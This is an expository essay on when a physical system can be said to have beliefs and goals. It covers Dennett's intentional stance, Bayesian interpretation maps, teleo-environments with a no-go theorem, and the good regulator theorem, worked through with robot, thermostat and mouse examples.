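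McGregor and Chrisley offer these conditions as sufficient for this style of explanation, without claiming that they are necessary. They decline to say whether the blob itself has beliefs. The conditions also admit cases one might want to exclude, such as McGregor and Chrisley's example of a rock rolling down a rugged slope. An onlooker who sees that nothing can stop the rock can predict, just from the fact that it will end up at the bottom, that it will cross a line painted halfway down. Suppose there is a hole at the bottom, and someone covers it while the rock is rolling. The cover can't affect the rock until it arrives, so the rock keeps to the path that would have ended in the hole. By the stated conditions, it behaves as if it wanted to be in the hole and believed that the hole was open.

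McGregor and Chrisley remark that the blob must somehow turn information about the ball's release into information about the chute, though the slope is too complicated for the scientist to see any pattern in it. The rock, by contrast, uses no information about the hole. If someone had moved the hole before releasing the rock, the rock would have rolled to the same spot. So locality explains how a system can act on a state of affairs that no longer holds, but a belief should also vary with the evidence that has reached the system.

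### The moved apple

For example, a robot standing midway between two tables sees an apple on the left-hand one. It turns its camera away, and someone moves the apple to the right-hand table. The robot then sets off to fetch the apple without looking again.

If we treat the apple as an attractor, we predict a turn to the right. If we say that the robot wants the apple and still believes it is on the left, we predict a turn to the left. For a robot that steers by memory, the second prediction is correct. Let x be the robot's position, a the apple's position and m the position stored in the robot's memory, with the left-hand table at −10 and the right-hand table at +10. An attractor at the apple gives

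x′ = x + 0.5(a − x)

and a robot starting from 0 would go to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. A robot that steers by memory follows

x′ = x + 0.5(m − x)

where m takes the value of a whenever the apple is in view and otherwise stays the same. It goes to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75.

A defender of attractors can answer that we can describe this behavior without the word "belief", and that the first equation simply left out the robot's memory, which is as physical as its wheels. Once we include m in the state, the dynamics also predict a left turn, with an attractor at x = m for as long as the robot doesn't look. When it reaches the empty table and looks around, m changes to +10 and the robot heads right.

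This reply is correct, and it applies to every other case too. A full description of a system's state and dynamics includes everything that could help predict the system, so a description by goals and beliefs can't predict anything more. McGregor and Chrisley call the two ways of reasoning equally valid, and say only that reasoning from the outcome is sometimes more practical.

A physical description and a description by goals and beliefs still differ in economy and in how well they extend to new situations. The robot's full state may include millions of stored bits and the current in every motor, and a second robot built from other parts would have a different state and different dynamics. "It wants the apple and thinks it is on the left" is short and predicts a left turn for both robots. If a crate is then put in the way, the equation with m in it, which describes runs across an open floor,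 predicts that the robot will drive straight into the crate. The description by goals and beliefs predicts a detour that still ends at the left-hand table. If the robot just pushes against the crate, that prediction is wrong and we have credited the robot with too much.

The defender of attractors can extend the equation to cover crates, or a robot that fetches other things. Suppose the robot can fetch any of 5 objects and can remember each as being in any of 8 places. A list of where it goes in each case would have 5 × 8 = 40 entries. One rule can replace the list: the robot goes to where it last saw the object it is fetching. The dynamical description can use this rule too, with one variable for the object and another for its remembered place, but those variables then play the roles of a goal and a belief under different names. The reply therefore shows that goals and beliefs need not be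 anything more than physical states, but it gives us no way to predict a robot with many errands without them.

Describing a system by goals and beliefs adds much less when there is only one apple and one stored number. If someone cups a warm hand around a thermostat's sensor, the heating will stay off in a cold room. Saying that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm adds nothing to saying that its sensor is warm. McCarthy similarly thought that ascribing beliefs to thermostats was legitimate but not very useful.

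### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett based a theory of belief on this kind of usefulness. To take what he called the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what would serve those wants if its beliefs were true. When we take the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up instead. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance. A lectern doesn't qualify because, although we could say that it wants to stay where it is, we can predict that it will stay there at least as well from physics.

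This seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. Dennett considered a Martian super-scientist who could predict people's behaviour from physics alone, without the intentional stance. People would then have beliefs relative to us but not relative to the Martian. Dennett answered with a story in which Mrs Gardner picks up the phone, says that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to buy some wine on the way. An ordinary listener predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating countless physical interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision at a junction five miles away. The listener's success looks like magic to the Martian, so the Martian must have missed something in the situation.

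In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if the data have a description shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has found it. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described as "01, five hundred times", but a thousand random digits usually have to be written out in full. The description may get some points wrong, provided that the saving is worth the errors. Talk of beliefs and goals can therefore pick out a real pattern even though people sometimes act irrationally and surprise us, and the Martian who ignores that pattern has overlooked a fact. Two people may still prefer different patterns in the same data, one briefer and the other more accurate, and Dennett thought that there need be no further fact about which of them is right.

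McGregor and Chrisley object that if the Martian can only calculate forwards, the story of the telephone call works just as well with the rock. The onlooker glances at the slope and predicts that the rock will cross the painted line, the Martian calculates every bounce, and the onlooker's prediction again seems miraculous. Yet nobody concludes that the rock has beliefs. McGregor and Chrisley also find Dennett's account circular, since he defines the stance in terms of belief and desire and then defines a believer as something the stance predicts. The charge of circularity seems to me less damaging than the rock example.

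The rock's descent is also a real pattern, and "it rolls downhill" describes it. So we can credit a system with beliefs only if describing it by beliefs and goals works better than every simpler description, not just better than tracking each particle.

### Indispensability as evidence

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adopts Dennett's test for agency, which is whether we need to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system in order to explain it well. List treats passing the test as evidence that the system really is an agent, whereas Dennett sometimes treats passing it as what being an agent consists in. List compares agency with gravity, which physicists believe in because their best explanations require it. On this view, a system might be an agent even if nobody has managed to explain it as one, and a successful explanation by goals might turn out to be misleading.

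One weakness in the comparison with gravity is that physicists need gravity however fast they can calculate, while someone who could keep track of all the particles in a system might not need to attribute beliefs to it. If so, our need to attribute beliefs may be due more to our own limits than to the system.

List has a better argument, about causes. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. When a committee member raises an arm to vote, the intention to vote "yes" makes the difference, but the exact state of the member's brain does not, because a slightly different brain state that carried the same intention would have raised the arm too. Similarly, many arrangements of the robot's circuits could store "left", and swapping one for another would not alter its course, but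 changing the remembered place would. A Martian who knew the state of every circuit could discover this difference by experiment, so the difference doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

Even this argument doesn't single out beliefs, because a thermostat's reading makes the difference to the heating in the same sense, while the exact arrangement of its atoms does not. List gives us good reason to think that some high-level causes are real, but whether one of them counts as a belief or a goal depends on what else it does, and on whether the beliefs we ascribe change consistently as evidence comes in.

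### Whether different effects would change the policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to argue against an earlier proposal, similar to Dennett's patterns, that an agent is a system whose behaviour we can compress by referring to an objective. That proposal considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent that is very good at stopping water. It is also hard to apply to a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of such a choice is too short to compress.

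Their own example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four. Choosing left then gives it the 0.7 chance, because it will usually slide to the right. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, will switch to choosing left.

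Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that holds over many trials, which the mouse can adapt to, from a change in a single trial that it can't know about. The moved apple was the second kind of change, so the robot's left turn isn't evidence against its being an agent. But if someone moved the apple every time the robot turned away, an agent that wanted the apple would eventually learn to go right.

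The criterion also helps with Scheffler's cat. We can ask what would change where the cat waits, rather than which things it would chase if they appeared. If the mice began to use another hole, a cat that was after mice would learn to wait there, but it would stay where it was if its owner began to put the cream in another room. The cream would still tempt it, but doesn't explain why it crouches at the hole. Some of the earlier trouble remains, since a cat that lost interest in mice whenever anyone interfered would seem to have had no goal. The test also doesn't settle how finely to describe the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how we can distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The cat might be after mice, or only after brown mice. Releasing some grey mice would decide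 between those two, but there will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested. This is a reason to doubt that any experiment can identify a goal completely, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the cat's waiting depends on mice and not on cream.

Kenton and colleagues apply the criterion to a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room, much like the one Levine connected to an air conditioner. In the equation for error correction with k = 0.5, each step now adds half the gap instead of removing it, so a room that starts 10 degrees too cold becomes 15 degrees too cold, then 22.5. The thermostat does not adapt, so by this criterion it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built it to switch on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues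 count the combination as an agent. Similarly, they count the process that trains a program by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because nothing it learns afterwards can change its policy.

They regard this as an insight about where simple agents get much of their goal-directedness, but including the creator makes the test very easy to pass. If a plumber picked out the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together also count as an agent. It would be odd to conclude that the rock has acquired a goal. We can use the criterion to check whether adaptation happens somewhere inside the boundary we have drawn, then draw the boundary more tightly to find which part is responsible.

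A robot can remember where the apple is and still fail the test. Suppose someone permanently reverses its steering. The robot remembers that the apple is on the left, sends its wheels the usual signal for a left turn, and goes right. If it keeps doing this no matter how many times it fails, it has kept track of the apple but not of what its own actions do.

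## When beliefs and goals can consistently be attributed

If we could attribute any belief to any physical state, we would learn nothing about a robot by saying it believes the apple is on the left. Dennett limits these attributions to those that help us predict what a system does. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) instead require that the beliefs change as Bayes' rule prescribes when evidence arrives.

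They begin with a machine, which is anything whose internal state changes, perhaps partly at random, in response to inputs. An interpretation map assigns a belief to each internal state, a belief being a set of probabilities for the possible states of something outside the machine. The map comes with a model, which gives the probability of each input under each of those possibilities. The map and the model are consistent if, whenever an input can move the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state follows by Bayes' rule from the belief assigned to the old one:

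ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) / P(s)

Here y is the old state, s is the input and y′ is the new state. The map assigns probability ψ(h | y) to hypothesis h when the machine is in state y, and the model assigns probability φ(s | h) to input s if h is true. P(s) is the probability of the input averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by the old beliefs.

### A robot with an unreliable camera

Suppose an apple lies on either the left or the right table and stays there. A robot's camera gives one reading per step, "left" or "right", and is correct three times out of four. The robot's memory holds a single whole number k, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 with each "left" and goes down by 1 with each "right". Virgo and colleagues analyse a counter of this kind. The map that suits it assigns to each k the following probability that the apple is on the left:

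3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ)

This gives 1/2 at k = 0, 3/4 at k = 1 and 9/10 at k = 2. To check the step from k = 1 to k = 2, we start with a belief of 0.75 and suppose the camera reads "left". The overall probability of that reading is (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.625, so Bayes' rule gives (0.75 × 0.75) / 0.625 = 0.9, as the map requires. If the camera reads "right" instead, the rule gives (0.75 × 0.25) / 0.375 = 0.5, the belief assigned to k = 0.

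Suppose that the memory has only three states, −1, 0 and 1, and that a "left" reading in state 1 leaves it there. The old map fails because Bayes' rule requires the belief to rise from 0.75 to 0.9, but the belief cannot change if the state does not. A different map works if we pair it with the model that the camera never errs. It assigns certainty to the two end states and a belief of 1/2 to the middle one. A "left" reading in the middle state takes the belief to (0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 1, and further "left" readings keep it there. A "right" reading in state 1 has probability zero under this model, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Virgo and colleagues allow the machine to do anything after an input that its attributed beliefs rule out, and compare this to how any conclusion follows from a contradiction in logic.

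A machine with only two states that remembers only the last reading can have uncertain beliefs if we change the model again. Suppose someone puts the apple on a randomly chosen table before each reading. Earlier readings are then irrelevant, and a "left" reading always produces a belief of (0.5 × 0.75) / 0.5 = 0.75. Updating beliefs about something that may change is called filtering. The condition for filtering is the same as before, except that the model also covers how the hidden thing changes.

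### Consistent beliefs can be false

The three-state robot's attributed beliefs are consistent even though its camera really errs a quarter of the time. Virgo and colleagues deliberately make their condition refer only to the machine's internal dynamics, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment might end up in another where the same inferences are wrong. Suppose someone moves the apple to the other table after every reading, and the camera makes no errors. The counter goes up and down by 1 forever, and the belief alternates between 1/2 and 3/4. The robot never detects the pattern, because in the model we attributed to it, the apple stays put.

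A machine can also have several consistent interpretations. Suppose the robot stores the numbers of "left" and "right" readings separately. We can still interpret it as working out which table the apple is on, using only the difference between the two numbers. We can also interpret it as estimating how often the camera reads "left", starting with every frequency between 0 and 1 equally probable. After three "left" readings and one "right", the first interpretation gives a belief of 0.9 that the apple is on the left, and so a probability of (0.9 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.7 that the next reading will be "left". The second gives that reading a probability of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67.

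Examining the memory could not show which of these the robot really expects. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether outside facts, such as what its designer intended or what natural selection favoured, could settle the question. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) bases a theorem about regulation on interpretation maps and leaves the choice of map to the observer, not the system. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) uses such maps to connect Bayesian reasoning with a principle from control theory.

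Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states carry the same belief, and some machines have no other. Suppose that a stray electric charge could knock the robot's memory from any state into any other, whatever the camera reads. After a "left" reading, the robot might be in any state, so every state would have to carry the same belief, the one Bayes' rule gives for that reading. Making the fault rarer would not help, because in finite machines the condition depends only on which changes are possible, not on how probable they are. This is a serious limitation, since real memories probably always have some chance of going wrong. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, which might tolerate rare faults.

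### Adding a goal

A machine can have consistent beliefs without using them. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem whose state is hidden from the agent. Each action earns a reward that depends on the hidden state, and may change that state. The agent also receives an observation at each step. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best action depends on the past only through the agent's current belief about the hidden state, so a solution can be a rule π* that gives an action for each belief.

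Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP and an interpretation map that meet two requirements. The beliefs must change consistently, taking into account the effects that the model gives to the machine's own actions. In every internal state m, the machine's output ω(m) must also be the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

Suppose the counting robot points at one of the tables at each step. It earns a reward of 1 for pointing at the apple and nothing otherwise, and pointing does not move the apple. The best action is to point at the table more likely to hold the apple, so the robot meets the definition if it points left when k is positive, right when k is negative, and either way when k = 0. The robot never observes the rewards. The hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need not exist physically. The proof that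 machines of this kind exist uses a decision problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978.

Suppose instead that the robot keeps pointing left at k = −1, where its belief in "left" is 1/4, and switches to the right at k = −2, where the belief is 1/10. We could explain this by saying that the robot wants apples on the left more. If finding an apple on the left earns r and finding one on the right earns 1, pointing left at k = −1 is better when 0.25r > 0.75, and pointing right at k = −2 is better when 0.1r < 0.9, so any r between 3 and 9 fits both choices. But we could also leave both rewards at 1 and suppose that the robot started out thinking "left" five times as probable as "right". Its belief in "left" would then be 5/8 at k = −1 and 5/14 at k = −2, and these beliefs also change consistently. As noted in Section 1, behaviour alone can fit many pairings of beliefs with goals, and here we could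 not tell which pairing is right even if we knew everything in the robot's memory.

The actions need to be optimal only according to the attributed model, just as the beliefs need to be consistent only with that model. Permanently reversing the robot's steering, for example, changes nothing inside its controller, so if the controller counted as an agent before, it still does, however long the robot drives the wrong way. Biehl and Virgo's definition classifies it as an agent with a false belief about its steering, whereas Kenton and colleagues would deny that it is an agent because its policy does not adapt. Biehl and Virgo's definition also does not depend on how a machine came to exist, but Kenton and colleagues sometimes count a machine and its designers together as an agent.

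Biehl and Virgo chose to assume exact Bayesian updating and optimal action so that they could state one precise definition. They do not present these assumptions as realistic, and they expect other choices to lead to other notions of an agent.

### Success that the agent cannot see

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do not consider a system's internal states. They imagine a theorist who knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The theorist asks whether this policy is the best possible way to achieve some goal in some environment. That environment need not resemble the system's real one.

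McGregor and colleagues call such an imagined environment a teleo-environment. At each step it takes in the system's action and produces an observation and a signal marking success or no success. The system receives only the observation. Its attributed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible, so further successes don't count. If the system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the theorist may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there. A single mathematical object represents both the belief and the goal, and they say that the two cannot easily be separated.

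An attribution should also remain usable as the system continues to act and observe. McGregor and colleagues found that it does, provided that the attributed beliefs change in an unusual way. In their example, the system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on the first step and entering environment X. Otherwise, it fails and enters environment Y. It needs action A to succeed again in X and action B to succeed for the first time in Y, but its observations do not reveal which environment it is in.

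The system should act as if it were certainly in Y, even though the probability of X given its observations is 0.9. In X it has already succeeded, so its choice matters only in Y, where A does not work. If B always works in Y, choosing B raises the probability of at least one success from 0.9 to 1. A system that updated its beliefs only on what it had observed would choose A, which is useless in both cases. Someone sending a second copy of an important letter, without knowing whether the first arrived, reasons in the same way. If only a postal strike could have stopped the first letter, the copy should go by courier, even if a strike was improbable.

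McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering. After each step, the attributed beliefs change by Bayes' rule as if the system had received three pieces of information: its own action, its actual observation, and a signal that it had not succeeded. The system never received that signal, which may be false.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and observations, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated on that sequence. If some other continuation did better in the updated environment, the system could follow its original policy up to that point and then switch, which would give it a higher overall probability of success. This would contradict the assumption that the original policy was optimal. The argument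 is a version of Bellman's principle, from the mathematics of planning, that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal.

The same paper shows with numbers how ordinary updating can go wrong. In this environment success has a probability of 3/4 at every step, provided that the system has always chosen action 0. Once it has succeeded, the environment starts requiring action 1 instead. A wrong action ends all chance of success from the next step onwards, but the success signal for the current step does not depend on it. A system that always chooses 0 is certain to succeed eventually. Suppose it has taken one step. If it updates only on its action and observation, it will put the probability that it has already succeeded at 3/4. By that reckoning, its chance of a success from now on is

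(1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 3/4) = 13/16

if it keeps choosing 0, and

(1/4 × 3/4) + (3/4 × 1) = 15/16

if it switches to 1. Ordinary updating therefore recommends switching, although that would lower the overall probability of at least one success from 1 to 15/16.

We can avoid the strange update by choosing a different attribution. McGregor and colleagues show how to alter any teleo-environment so that no success can follow the first one, without changing any policy's overall probability of success. After this alteration, ordinary updating gives the right answer. In the example with X and Y, the system would still put the probability of X at 0.9, but it could no longer succeed under X, so it would choose B for the remaining 0.1 chance of Y. Value-laden filtering therefore comes from describing the goal in a way that includes successes the system has no reason to want, and the system's behavior doesn't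 force us to describe it that way.

### A goal for every deterministic policy

McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no randomness, there is a teleo-environment in which that policy does better than every other. We therefore cannot recognise agents just by looking for policies that are optimal for some teleo-environment.

The proof takes any deterministic policy, however pointless, and constructs an environment for it. As long as the system does exactly what the policy would do, the environment produces a random observation at each step and signals success with probability 3/4. If the system ever does anything else, the environment changes permanently into one where success never occurs.

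The probability that a system following the chosen policy has not succeeded after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the system is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy differs from the chosen one after some finite sequence of observations. Suppose that there are two possible observations and that the other policy first differs on the third step, after one particular pair of them. The probability of getting that pair without any success is (1/2 × 1/4)² = 1/64. There is a 1/4 chance that the third step also fails, and after that success is impossible. The other policy therefore fails with a probability of at least 1/256, compared with zero for the chosen policy.

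The construction needs both kinds of chance. Random observations ensure that the environment tests the system in every situation, and uncertain success ensures that any deviation leaves the system worse off. Any value strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4.

Policies that involve chance cannot be uniquely optimal in this way. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between left and right has a probability of success halfway between those of a robot that goes left and a robot that goes right, so one of those two must do at least as well. But every policy, including the coin-tosser's, is optimal in an environment where actions make no difference to success.

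Earlier papers used similar constructions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) applied one to AIXI, an idealised learning agent that considers every computable environment. It showed that AIXI will follow any computable policy if its initial beliefs give enough weight to environments where deviating from that policy leads to "hell", a reward of zero forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) specifies that the policy's action is the only optimal one as long as AIXI expects more than a small, fixed amount of reward from following the policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) keeps the environment fixed and changes the rewards instead. It proves that for any policy in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal, and makes it the only optimal policy if it is deterministic. We can therefore rationalise whatever a system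 does if we can freely choose either its beliefs or its rewards.

The problem remains even if we study the system's inner workings, at least under Biehl and Virgo's definition. Consider a perfectly reliable turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when someone pushes through. We can attribute to it the belief that a second turnstile somewhere locks and unlocks exactly when the first does, and the goal of matching that turnstile. The attributed beliefs are certain and change consistently, and the turnstile always acts optimally given them, so the definition counts it as an agent. The same is true of any deterministic machine with finitely many possible inputs. But the definition excludes a capable robot with a slightly faulty memory. If its memory might jump from any state to any other, the robot has the same belief in every state, so it could satisfy the definition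 only by always giving the same output.

### What the result rules out

McGregor and colleagues' theorem, which they call "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", shows that being optimal for some goal cannot by itself separate agents from other systems. More observation would not help, since the theorist in their account already knows everything the system would do. For example, a doorstop that stays still acts optimally if it "believes" that moving would rule out success forever. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the same problem with a creature that only twitches, since we can always find a utility function that its twitching maximises.

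The difference between doorstops and people must therefore lie in something other than the existence of a goal for which their behaviour is optimal. One proposal is to restrict which goals we may attribute. The essay *a simple toy coherence theorem* points out that the trivial constructions reward a system for what it does along the way. If only the final state can have value, some policies are no longer optimal for any non-trivial values. Suppose a traveller can reach either of two towns, C and D, from each of two crossroads, but always goes to C from one and to D from the other. If only the destination matters, this policy can't be optimal unless C and D are equally good.

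The restriction works because we assumed that the traveller knows where the roads lead. If we can also choose the traveller's beliefs, we can suppose that the traveller prefers C and wrongly thinks that the second road to D leads to C. Limits on goals therefore require limits on beliefs. We might require that beliefs respond to evidence, so that a traveller who has reached D many times by the second road no longer expects it to lead to C. But a system that follows its policy never gets evidence against the theorem's imagined environments, because the punishment for deviating appears only if the system deviates.

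### Limited memory

Another response is to account for limits on what a system can remember or compute. McGregor and colleagues compare a policy only with others that have the same limits. Their main example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from decision theory. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second. The driver has no memory and so cannot tell whether they have already passed any exits.

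Always continuing never works, and always exiting means leaving at the first exit. If the driver continues with probability p at every exit, the probability of passing the first and leaving at the second is

p × (1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best policy for a driver without memory is therefore to toss a coin at every exit, and no other memoryless policy does as well. With limited memory, then, a policy that involves chance can be uniquely optimal.

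The example also shows that the attributed beliefs may no longer update consistently. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the driver should leave at the next one, so exiting with probability 0.99 would be much better than tossing a coin. But the driver remembers nothing and tosses the coin anyway. The coin-tossing policy was optimal for the original problem but is not optimal for the updated one, even among memoryless policies.

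McGregor and colleagues' second example shows that randomness and a complete lack of memory are not the only sources of the trouble. Their system has n memory states. It must begin with a special opening action and then repeat each signal it has just received, which is one of n possible signals. Doing both perfectly takes n + 1 states, so the best system with n states fails to repeat one of the signals. After the opening action, it would do better to use all its states for repeating signals, but its fixed machinery prevents this.

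Limits like these make the framework more realistic, but they do not solve the triviality problem. If a deterministic policy beats every other policy in an environment built for it, it also beats every other policy in any smaller set that includes it. Restricting the comparison therefore removes none of the trivial attributions, and it can create new cases in which a policy is uniquely optimal, as the absent-minded driver example shows.

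### Choosing among attributions

Restricting the attributions may help more than restricting the system. The environment in McGregor and colleagues' proof must contain a complete copy of the policy to detect deviations from it. For the fetching robot in Section 3, the environment would have to include a list of all 40 destinations, which one short rule could replace. If we preferred short attributions, we would therefore discard the one that merely repeats the robot's behaviour.

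A description in terms of beliefs and goals has to improve on every simpler description, as with the rolling rock in Section 3. "It believes that moving would be disastrous" is a short description of a doorstop, but "it stays where it is" is shorter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes a similar requirement to philosophers who, like Dennett, explain belief in terms of interpretation.

A preference for simplicity can rule out the turnstile's imaginary twin, but it will not always be enough to choose between two sensible attributions. The robot that kept pointing left could have wanted apples on the left more, or it could have started out more confident that the apple was there, and neither explanation is obviously simpler.

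McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework lacks such a ranking. They say a "crucial missing component" of their work is Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, and they suspect that the answer might lie in bounded rationality. They consider it a strength that the framework allows many attributions, because we choose whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it. That is reasonable if the aim is to map everything we could consistently say about a system. But we still need a way to compare attributions if we want to know whether a particular system has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) tries to provide one by measuring how far we can see a system as optimising a goal.

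The framework also leaves out the form a belief takes. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs are true in the same circumstances. A teleo-environment cannot represent this difference, because it specifies only what the system takes the world to be like. McGregor and colleagues think the difference concerns how a system processes information, and that it would matter for explaining the pattern of the system's delays and mistakes.

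## Whether pursuing a goal requires a causal model

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby concluded that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which was also the title of their paper. They inferred that engineers should always begin a control problem by building a model of the system they want to control. The idea spread through control theory and cognitive science, but the paper's proof supports a much weaker claim than the title.

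Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. Suppose a heater has two identical switches. A regulator that tosses a coin to decide which switch to press when the room is cold keeps the temperature just as steady as one that always presses the left-hand switch, but its response depends on the coin as well as the room. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex". The remaining regulators have one definite response to each state, and Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to responses as a model. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that Conant and Ashby's proof therefore covers only some good regulators,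 as two bloggers had noticed earlier.

Even those regulators have a model only in a weak sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping may assign the same response to every state. A heater jammed at full power would therefore count as a model of a hut if it happened to keep the hut at a constant temperature. Predictability is also a poor measure of success, since a regulator that held the room at a steady 50°C would score as well as one that held it at 20°C.

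Researchers in artificial life have designed many systems that perform tasks with no obvious internal model. Valentino Braitenberg described simple imaginary vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their motors. If each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards a lamp, because the sensor nearer the lamp speeds up the wheel further from it. Randall Beer studied simulated agents, controlled by small neural networks, that move from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Nothing in these systems clearly stands for the lamp or the falling object.

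### Reading beliefs off successful regulation

Virgo and his co-authors try to preserve the claim by changing what it means to have a model. They count a regulator as having a model if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it. Their interpretation map is simpler than the Bayesian ones in Section 4, and a belief is just a set of states the environment might be in, without probabilities.

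A thermostat with two states, on and off, shows how the theorem works. Suppose the room warms by 1°C per step when the thermostat is on and cools by 1°C per step when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19°C or below, "medium" at 20°C and "warm" at 21°C or above. A "cold" reading turns the thermostat on, a "warm" reading turns it off, and a "medium" reading leaves it as it was.

The observer first chooses a good set G, which contains the acceptable combinations of a thermostat state and a room temperature. If any temperature from 19°C to 21°C is acceptable, G contains six combinations. Two of them lead straight out of G, because a thermostat that is on at 21°C heats the room to 22°C, and one that is off at 19°C lets it cool to 18°C. The other four lead only to one another:

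on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

These four combinations form a regulating set R. A regulating set must contain at least one combination, lie inside the good set, and be forward-closed, meaning a system that starts in it never leaves. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

We can read the thermostat's beliefs directly off R. The belief ψ(x) that goes with state x is the set of temperatures that R pairs with x. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21°C. These beliefs are consistent if they always satisfy

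update(ψ(x), a, s) ⊆ ψ(x′)

Here a is the action that the agent takes in state x, s is the reading it then receives, and x′ is its next state. The left-hand side is what a careful reasoner would conclude from the old belief, the action and the reading. A thermostat that is on starts with the belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C and heats it, so the room must now be at 20 or 21°C. If the reading is "warm", only 21°C remains, and the thermostat turns off, a state whose belief includes 21°C. If the reading is "medium", only 20°C remains, but the thermostat stays on and its belief goes back to 19 or 20°C. The theorem allows an agent to forget information in this way, so long as it never rules out a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

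The agent also needs a goal. In each state x, the goal φ(x) is the set of temperatures that G pairs with x, which for this thermostat is always 19, 20 or 21°C. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which its goal is always satisfied. The proof has three steps, each of which matches a condition on R with a condition on the beliefs:

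- R is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently. In both cases, if the environment could be in some state now, its next state must be one that goes with the agent's next state.
- R contains at least one combination exactly when some state of the agent has a belief that leaves at least one possibility open.
- R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x, so that everything the agent considers possible satisfies its goal.

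This applies to every good regulator in a deterministic world with discrete time steps. Virgo and his co-authors say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance. The good set may also concern the agent instead of its surroundings. An animal that only keeps its own temperature within limits still counts as having beliefs about its environment, because R pairs its bodily states with states of the environment.

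### Doorstops and detectives

The theorem is so general because its requirements are so weak. The paper describes the two maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise", and illustrates the consequence with a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it has only one belief, that the door and everything around it are in one of the conditions in R. If that is true now, it will be true at the next step, so the belief never has to change. The doorstop therefore has a model of its environment, possibly a very complicated one, but nothing that happens to the doorstop affects what it believes.

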